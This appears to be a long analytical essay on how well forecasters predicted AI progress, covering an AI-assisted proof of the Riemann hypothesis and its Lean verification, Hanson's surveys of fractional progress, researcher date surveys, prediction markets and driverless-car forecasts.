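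Alpöge and Claude reached the full proof on 16 November, 41 days after the start of the timeline, and Alpöge announced it on the 20th. Alpöge says that he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem, and that Claude then went far ahead of him. Instead of repeated zeros, Claude used a long chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a similar statement about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

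### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem matches Mathlib's statement, and several independently written programs then accepted the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

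Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewritten version, which also passed. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

Hardly anyone understood the argument at this point. One expert said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Claude's version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it unreadable, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Mathematicians took several years to check Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.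 A forecaster who predicted the discovery date exactly but allowed a similar time for checking would have given a date several years too late.

### What the partial results were worth

A forecaster can use a partial result to judge the route to a proof or the ability of whoever found it. August's result was of little help in judging the route. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect its techniques to lead to a full proof either. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would leave room for exceptions, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the zeros. Maynard may well have been right, since Alpöge describes the final argument as a descendant of Stepanov's.

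The same result was much more informative about Claude. Mathematicians had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from about a third in 1974 to 41.6% by around 2020. At that pace, reaching 67.2% would have taken more than 150 more years. Maynard thought the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

October's result also gave evidence about how the Riemann hypothesis might be proved. Williams recalls that in March, Terence Tao told an interviewer that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The need for new mathematics was the best argument for a distant date, and it was why Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as their example of one that nobody could date. But the quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, and the mathematician Alexander Dunn called it a surprising synthesis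 of well-known ideas. An AI system that has read most of the literature is well placed to look for such connections. Tao described the result as the biggest advance on the subject in fifty years, yet still suggested that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. That wording allows for earlier dates, so it is not quite a median, but few people would say "by 2050" if they thought 2026 was likely.

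Scott Aaronson did draw the stronger conclusion, at a dinner the night before the announcement. When someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He gave the 3/8 result as his reason and did not offer a date.

The public evidence could have supported about a 5% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in the 45 days from 6 October to 20 November. AI solved one Millennium problem between 20 May, when it produced its first famous proof, and 6 October. Six problems were open until 8 September and five after that, so adding up the time each was open gives about 26 months, with one success. Because the estimate rests on a single success, it is very uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could have been forty times lower or five and a half times higher, which puts the chance anywhere from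 0.1% to 27%. The choice to start counting in May is also easier to make with hindsight. Still, a 5% chance in 45 days corresponds to a median wait of a little over a year and a half, much sooner than a forecast of 2035.

Success rates on long lists of problems also rose. In January a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 open Erdős problems and solved four, or 0.6%. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, by Quanta Magazine's count, from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. The lists differ, and some of the October results are only partial solutions, so a curve fitted to these three rates would be unreliable. But a forecaster could have used them to help judge whether the solver had changed.

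Metaculus users did respond to some of this evidence. Their median moved from the 2040s in July to about 2035 in November. If forecasters always use everything they know, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of moves towards earlier dates suggests that they are reacting too slowly. But the run here is short, and forecasts for any problem that is solved early will tend to move towards earlier dates. Forecasters also lacked private information, because Alpöge and Claude did their decisive work between October and mid-November without announcing it.

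### Reasons to excuse the forecasters

The median of December 2059 came from only 21 people, so one or two new forecasters could have shifted it by years. A small sample can make a forecast erratic, but it doesn't explain why so many separate forecasts were too late. The panel of 339 experts was large and carefully chosen, yet its forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 would imply, at a constant rate, only about a 5% chance of success within the ten months that AI actually took.

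A better excuse for the Metaculus forecast is that some of its entries were stale. Mowshowitz points out that many users do not update their forecasts, so the displayed 2035 was probably later than what active forecasters believed. If thirty people entered 2045 a year ago and never returned, while twenty active users now say 2030, an unweighted median would still be 2045. Metaculus gives recent entries more weight, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. Other evidence supports him. According to Williams, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Prediction markets, where traders can change their positions at any time, also put low odds on a proof. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the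 proof came as a huge surprise to most people who followed the subject.

The rules of a question can also make a forecast look worse than it was. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will solve a Millennium problem by itself, with the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies the Riemann proof, and Quanta Magazine judges that his expertise was needed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof looks like a better candidate, but it would count only after a journal had published it. Perelman never submitted his proof to a journal, so the publication rule would have excluded him too. Anyone who read the question closely had good reason to choose a later date than for the discovery itself, though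 publication would normally add a few years at most. The rules do not explain the forecasts of 2059 and 2035, which did not require AI to work alone.

Some people suggested afterwards that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, a writer on the dangers of AI, accepted this but answered that better methods for building AI might then also be easier to find than expected. There is some reason to think people had overestimated the difficulty, since most serious mathematicians avoided the problem as a waste of time. Scientific American titled its article *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. A forecaster who counted 167 years as 167 failed attempts was therefore including many years in which hardly anyone tried, whereas Claude tried 650 ideas in one session.

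Choosing an easy problem after the fact is a less likely explanation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that after earlier successes people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test, so it is fairer evidence than the unit distance conjecture, which few people outside combinatorics had been watching.

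### Claude's forecast and the odds on P versus NP

Claude was no better at forecasting its own success. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The short window explains only part of this low figure. A constant rate with a median in 2035 gives about 0.9% for 40 days, which is nearly twenty times Claude's figure and above its 0.5% limit. The half-life of 117 years for well-known conjectures gives 0.06%, so Claude's answer was close to what the record of human mathematicians alone would suggest. Alpöge and Claude had gone from the October announcement to a proof in 41 days, so 40 days was not obviously too short.

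Afterwards, Claude said its main mistake was ignoring the fact that someone was asking. People rarely ask whether the Riemann hypothesis will be proved in the next 40 days unless they have heard something. If a recent or imminent proof makes the question 100 times as likely, an initial probability of 0.05% rises to about 5%. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks Claude had no good basis for its confidence anyway.

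Within days, traders also began revising their forecasts for P versus NP. A real-money market had given a 5% chance that someone would settle the problem before 2028, and the price rose above 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low and has no firm view on the new price for 2028. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. For the Riemann proof alone to justify that, it would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP was going to be settled before 2028 as if it was not. A trader who had started at 20% would need a factor of only four to reach 50%, which is easier to believe. The proof shows that AI can solve a very hard problem, but P versus NP may need ideas of a kind that no existing work contains.

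The market's prices for different dates also fit together badly. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified solution in the last 37 days of the year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 would be 85%. A constant rate that gives 50% by then would give only 6% for the 37 days. Mowshowitz also thinks 16% was too high and the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. Prices so concentrated on the near future would make sense if traders suspected that a laboratory already had a solution and was about to publish it. Basu and Sabin reported that rumours of that kind were circulating in late November. Traders had some reason to take these rumours seriously, because OpenAI had started its own work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour, but a rumour about an unnamed problem is weak evidence that someone has solved this one.

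## Surveys asking what fraction of the way AI has come

A field such as language processing can be partly solved, unlike a mathematical problem, so a forecaster can ask how far along it is. The economist Robin Hanson tried this in 2012 in *AI Progress Estimate*. He had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993 and had just returned to a conference on probability methods in AI. He guessed that this area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked researchers he met elsewhere the same question and added their answers to his post.

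Hanson turned such an answer into a date by assuming that the field would keep its past speed. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 20/0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it, so 380 years remain. At 10%, the total is 200 years and 180 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly many centuries.

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that speed |
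|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings (2013) | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
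| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson collected about 15 answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median of 372 years from 2020. A 5% answer from 2012 produces this figure, since it implies 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If every subfield in the table had to reach it, the wait would be about 4,000 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that a few fast subfields might be enough and that some necessary subfields might not exist yet.

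Hanson's later respondents were less sure that progress was steady. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table below it lists four. All four date from 2014 or later, and none of the researchers Hanson asked in 2012 reported any acceleration. Three of the four said it had come within the last five years.

### Veterans and newcomers

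In 2016 AI Impacts included a version of Hanson's question in a survey of machine-learning researchers, asking how far each person's area had come since they started working in it. The answers implied a much shorter wait, especially those from people who had started recently.

| Time in the field | Usable answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
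| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |

Experience therefore seems to explain part of the gap between 36 years and 372, though eight veterans are a very small group. The choice of subfields may explain some of the rest, since the 2016 survey went only to machine-learning researchers, none of whom named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation as their area.

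One reason veterans give longer estimates may be that progress sped up. Suppose a field stood at 0 points in 1996, 4 in 2011 and 10 in 2016, with human level at 100. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen a gain of 10 points in 20 years, and at that rate the remaining 90 would take 180 years. Someone who joined in 2011 has seen a gain of 6 points in five years, and at that rate the remaining 90 would take 75 years. Their estimates differ by more than a century even though they agree about the history. In the survey, 67% of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the field.

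Newcomers may also overrate the advances they have seen, and Hanson trusts the veterans more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that people with long experience know how many kinds of problem remain, and can list the simplifications that made the task easier for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. That is a good reason to consult veterans about what is missing, but a weaker reason to use their average speed over twenty years, which includes the slow early years. The recent speed is the better guide if the faster pace lasts.

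Researchers asked directly for a date said human-level AI was thirty or forty years away, while answers to Hanson's question implied centuries. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015), which predates the 2016 survey, gives nine possible explanations for this gap. One is that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, and make the same mistake when asked directly for a date. Another is that Hanson's conversational method led people to agree with him. A third is that researchers expect steady percentage growth and don't think of that as acceleration.

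The 2016 results are evidence against explanations based only on the type of question. When asked directly how long it would take to reach an even chance of human-level AI, the median respondent said 40 years, or 36 from 2020, which matches the estimate from fractional progress. Hanson's much longer estimate is therefore probably due more to whom he asked. However, the exact match is partly luck, because other wordings of the direct question gave quite different dates.

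### What the extrapolation implies about computing

Critics of the 372-year figure object that past progress depended on rapidly growing computing power. In the two decades before 2012, the computation available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If it kept growing at that rate for another 372 years, it would grow by a factor of 1,000^(372/20), or about 10^56. A more careful estimate assumes that the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years and that spending grows with the world economy, which gives a factor of about 10^53.

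GPT-3, one of the largest models in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Multiplying that by 10^53 gives 10^76 operations for a single training run. Erdil's upper limit for all the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence is about 10^45. Hanson's extrapolation allows human-level AI 10^31 times that much, which is more than physics would permit. Computing can't grow like that for centuries, so "the past rate of progress" cannot simply continue.

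The critics infer that later increases in computing will bring more visible progress than earlier ones. They point to chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans. If researchers built an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities, most would probably say it was much less than 99% of the way to human level.

One reply is that computing may not be what holds AI back, since more of it does not help people who don't know what to build. Hanson, however, gives hardware a large role because it lets researchers try ideas that used to be too expensive. He has also described the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy, about twenty of them in three centuries. On that view, human-level AI requires a great deal of economic growth, so its arrival date depends on how fast the economy grows. Hanson has considered a future in which emulated human brains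 make the economy double every month, so that the last ten doublings take ten months.

The comparison with evolution makes 372 years hard to defend. It does not give a better date, because evolution's total is an upper limit only if researchers can run an equally effective search.

Hanson also rejects a common way of estimating the chance of early arrival from a long average wait. If human-level AI depended on one sudden discovery with an average wait of 200 years, the chance would be about 0.5% every year. Hanson thinks innovation consists mostly of many small advances, and cites the fairly smooth improvement in the best locomotives since about 1800. If AI instead needs 100 steps in a row, each taking two years on average, the average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only 20 years, so arrival within five years is practically impossible. This argument works if forecasters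 know roughly how many steps remain, and Hanson relies on veterans' estimates of the distance for that number.

### A distance without a unit

What fraction of the way AI has come depends on the scale a researcher has in mind, because AI progress has no agreed unit as road distance does. For example, one dollar invested at 10% a year grows to one billion dollars after about 217 years and ten billion after about 241. If the target is ten billion, someone who measures progress in dollars will call the investment 10% complete at year 217 and expect the total to take 2,170 years, although only 24 more are needed. Someone who counts in factors of ten will call it 10% complete after 24 years, when it reaches ten dollars, and will estimate the total correctly.

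Researchers asked how far work on analogical reasoning has come have no established measure to consult. A reader commenting on Hanson's post suggested that newer methods, including arithmetic on numerical representations of words, had advanced the subject by less than 15%, but nobody could show whether the true figure was 3% or 40%.

The goal against which people measure progress also changes. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever has since worked. This precaution is sensible, but it requires people to remember what they once thought the field would involve. Work on a problem also reveals new parts of it. If a field advances from 10 points to 20 while its researchers discover that human level lies at 200 points rather than 100, they can truthfully answer "10%" both times.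 Hanson recalled in the 2019 interview that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything.

Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave Hanson an answer that varied by task. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, and that search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages but still had a long way to go in answering deeper questions. Any single percentage for the whole field would therefore depend on how much each task counts.

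### Asking for a date instead

Surveys that ask for dates avoid the problem of units, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and, in a separate question, when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

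| Survey | Median for all tasks | Median for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the 69-year gap between the two forecasts in 2023 has no obvious justification. Grace and colleagues mention two possible causes. First, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Second, before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be one of the last automated. Thinking about a particular difficult job may have made full automation seem further away.

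Readers can easily miss how similar the questions were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the first as asking about AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That standard is much easier than the survey's own and makes the gap look more reasonable than it is.

The answers also depend on which numbers people are given. Grace and colleagues gave some people probabilities and asked for years, and gave others years and asked for probabilities. The first group gave AI an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. Researchers who combine such answers must also choose a curve to fit to each person's three estimates and a way to average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that these steps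 require several judgement calls.

Hanson sees the inconsistency as a reason to prefer his method, because he thinks people asked about AI in general rely on simple, abstract theories, while those asked about their own subfield remember the obstacles. But Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents how far their own areas had come. In 2023 the median answer implied human-level performance in 19 years, sooner than the 24 years they got by asking directly about all tasks. Evidently, people who think about their own subfield don't always give answers that imply centuries.

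The 2016 survey also included dates for 32 specific milestones, which Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares with events up to 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. The 2022 forecasts for the same milestones did much worse, with nine milestones arriving early and none late. Some had already been met when researchers gave dates for them. Respondents expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but Alexander's judges decided that a program had reached that level in 2019. Respondents also expected five other abilities to take four to ten years, but the judges credited all five to ChatGPT, which was released about three months after the survey.

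Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone forecast moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. Some forecasts moved much earlier. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and AI was proving such theorems by 2026.

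AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as coming soon. More recent forecasts come from the expert panel that also considered the Millennium problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

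The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%), and the overall median falls roughly in the late 2050s.

The results still depend on who answers as much as they did in 2016. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that also considered machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and half of the group expected such machines by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Their early dates fit the pattern among newcomers, but many also worried about AI causing human extinction, so they were not a typical sample of young researchers.

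Recent progress supports the people who forecast earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts and superforecasters had both expected slower progress than occurred. This is weak evidence about the last steps to AGI, but it is a reason not to discount newcomers' estimates merely because they are newcomers.

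### The 2012 subfields in 2026

Hanson's method also implies how far each subfield should have come by 2026. Language processing would have covered about 33% of the distance at the rate Cardie's answer implies, counting from twenty years before she gave it, and 15% at the rate Kautz's implies. Analogical reasoning would have covered 8.5% at the rate Mitchell's implies.

These figures look much too low for language. Claude's August 2026 result on the zeta function's zeros began with a request in everyday English, which would be surprising if the field were only a third of the way to human level. But a correct proof is much more direct evidence of mathematical ability than of language ability. It doesn't show whether a system can follow a joke or notice what a speaker has left unsaid, and researchers in the 1990s would have counted both as part of understanding language.

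The evidence on analogy is less direct. In October, OpenAI's model carried Stepanov's method over from finite number systems to ordinary whole numbers, which is very demanding analogical reasoning. But mathematicians already knew the two settings were analogous, so the result does not measure how well AI notices an unfamiliar likeness between everyday situations.

Husfeldt's subfield, producing explanations that people can understand, may have advanced less. Even Alpöge found Claude's prose version of the full Riemann proof unreadable. But this was one extraordinarily difficult proof, and a human author might also have struggled to explain it.

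## Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a well-known case in AI of a technology arriving later than forecast. In 2007 six vehicles finished a race through mock city streets organised by DARPA, a US military research agency. Google began a project in 2009 that became the company Waymo in 2016. Test cars could soon keep to their lane, obey traffic lights and avoid other vehicles, so few problems seemed to remain, and many companies announced arrival dates.

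The level of automation each company promised matters. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, explains the standard scale. At Level 2, a driver must stay alert at all times. A Level 4 car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car would need none anywhere, and no such car exists.

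### Forecasts from 2012 to 2020

| When and who | Target | What the company had shown |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012, Sergey Brin of Google | "Ordinary people" can use self-driving cars within five years, roads unspecified | 300,000 miles of tests with staff behind the wheel |
| August 2013, Nissan | Several "commercially viable" self-driving models on sale by 2020 | A prototype on a closed course |
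| August 2016, Ford | Cars without steering wheels or pedals, carrying ride-hailing passengers in mapped city areas in 2021 | A small test fleet with engineers on board |
| October 2016, Elon Musk of Tesla | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls | A video of a short drive with a person in the driver's seat |
| November 2017, General Motors (GM) | A driverless ride service in dense cities in 2019 | Test cars in San Francisco with safety drivers |
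| March 2018, Waymo | Up to 20,000 new cars in two years from 2020, giving up to a million driverless trips a day | A few minivans with nobody at the wheel in a Phoenix suburb |
| April 2019, Musk | Over a million robotaxis in 2020, mostly customers' own Teslas, empty where regulators allowed | Rides for investors with an employee at the wheel |
| July 2020, Musk | The basic functions of Level 5 complete that year | Driver assistance that needed an alert driver |

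Brin's prediction came closest. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after his prediction instead of five. GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, about three years late. Ford missed its date and in 2022 stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its system.

Forecasts of scale were much less accurate. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That is about 7% of the million a day that was forecast, more than four years after the two-year deadline. Musk forecast a million robotaxis, but Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet in the United States, covered 4,488 cars in its latest recall.

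The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts by executives, dating from 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reports that eighteen had come due and none had come true, though his strict definition of driverless may affect some of those judgments. Executives also had commercial reasons to name early dates. Musk's dates kept moving, as did the forecast dates for fusion power.

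### Why a demonstration says little about a date

A demonstration is too short to show that a car is safe. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, according to Waymo's safety data. A car with a hundred times that rate would have one every 2,650 miles, and would still complete a ten-mile demonstration without an injury crash 99.6% of the time.

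In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Driverless service didn't open to the public there until 2025. The ride showed that the car could drive one route on one day, but a public service has to handle whatever happens on thousands of routes.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the difficulties of driving become apparent gradually. Engineers can't learn how a car copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't meet many fire crews until it has driven a long way. The essay's examples include people disabling cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and a Cruise car that stopped in wet concrete. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of rare situation and a car meets each about once in a million miles. It will meet one of them every thousand miles on average, so a ten-mile demonstration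 has a 99% chance of including none. A fleet that drives a million miles a day will meet about a thousand a day.

Some problems appear only when the fleet is large. When traffic lights lost power, Waymo's cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. This worked in small power cuts, but in December 2025 a power cut across much of San Francisco produced so many requests that replies came late and stopped cars blocked junctions.

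### How many miles would prove it

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to compare death rates. In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes the result. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has exactly that rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−0.0000000109n). The fleet must drive far enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

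n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

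Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people, and calculates that 67 million miles would be enough for 50% confidence. Measuring more common events also takes less driving. Waymo's benchmark for crashes that cause serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough for 95% confidence.

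RAND's figure shows that a company cannot prove its cars' death rate by testing alone before it opens a service. Companies opened services anyway, because regulators accepted other evidence. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, most of them after the service opened to the public. Those miles do not complete RAND's test, because Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software also keeps changing, so old miles are partly evidence about a system no longer in use.

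### Permits, costs and new cities

A company also needs permission to deploy driverless cars on public roads. In California, it must get a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and the state's utilities commission decides separately on passenger services. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, the number of companies with permits to test with a driver has fallen from 58 to 36, and only Waymo now has a permit to deploy cars without a driver.

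The service also has to pay for itself. The laser sensor on Google's early cars cost about $75,000, and Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut this cost by 90%. Driverless cars still need some human labour. Brooks describes remote workers who advise the cars, and gig workers whom Waymo pays around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

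Each new city takes further work. In Dallas, Waymo began carrying passengers from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The company had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for more than forty years when he published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. Most are marked NET ("no earlier than") and give the earliest year he thought something might happen. Others are marked BY and give the year by which he expected it to happen. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. He promised to score the list every January until 2050.

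His method was to ask what remained unsolved and how fast each kind of change normally happens. In essays in 2017 he had described situations that he thought a driverless car could not handle, such as a narrow street where drivers and pedestrians use eye contact to settle who goes first, or a police officer giving spoken instructions. He also distinguished between the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy. He thinks people go wrong by assuming these speeds are the same.

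| Prediction made in 2018 | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo serves 14 cities, but with cars used only as taxis |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 36 more cities needed |
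| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | A similar service in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concludes that his predictions held up "pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he had expected electric cars to reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was only about 8%. But a "no earlier than" date can be wrong only if the event comes too soon, so a sceptic can build a good record without much insight, as with fusion. Brooks's record is still impressive because the executives had committed to such early dates, and many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

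His clearest miss is the date of 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years early. He does not score the prediction as a plain error, because remote workers help the cars. He calls this kind of verdict "hemming and hawing" and uses it when a technology seems to have arrived but relies on people the companies do not mention.

Some readers think this is unfair. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, an online discussion that calvinfo started, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and noted that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. A disengagement occurs when a person takes over or the system gives up control during testing, so the figure leaves out much of the remote advice that Brooks has in mind. He writes that cars are believed to need this advice every few miles. Hubbard's figures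 from the California regulator show 161,824 stops for remote help in 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles. That count may leave out requests that a car sends without stopping, but it suggests that help is much rarer than Brooks thought.

The critics have the better case. Brooks originally compared the service with Uber and ordinary taxis, and did not mention remote advice. Passengers in San Francisco can get that service, even if running it takes more labour than they realise. How often the cars need help matters more for whether Waymo can make money than for whether Brooks's prediction was right.

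Brooks had been sceptical for eight years and mostly right, but in the same scorecard he was also too sceptical about Tesla. He thought its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment and might never arrive. Less than a year later, by December 2026, this car, the Cybercab, was operating in Austin and Dallas, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

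### Services in late 2026

Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026, as Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its fleets differ widely in size, with over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area but only dozens in Denver, according to Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, a record for the state.

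Waymo's growth has slowed. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. In November 2026 Waymo still reported only that it gave more than half a million.

Waymo's data up to June 2026 show that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, at three instead of about 58. A separate IIHS comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

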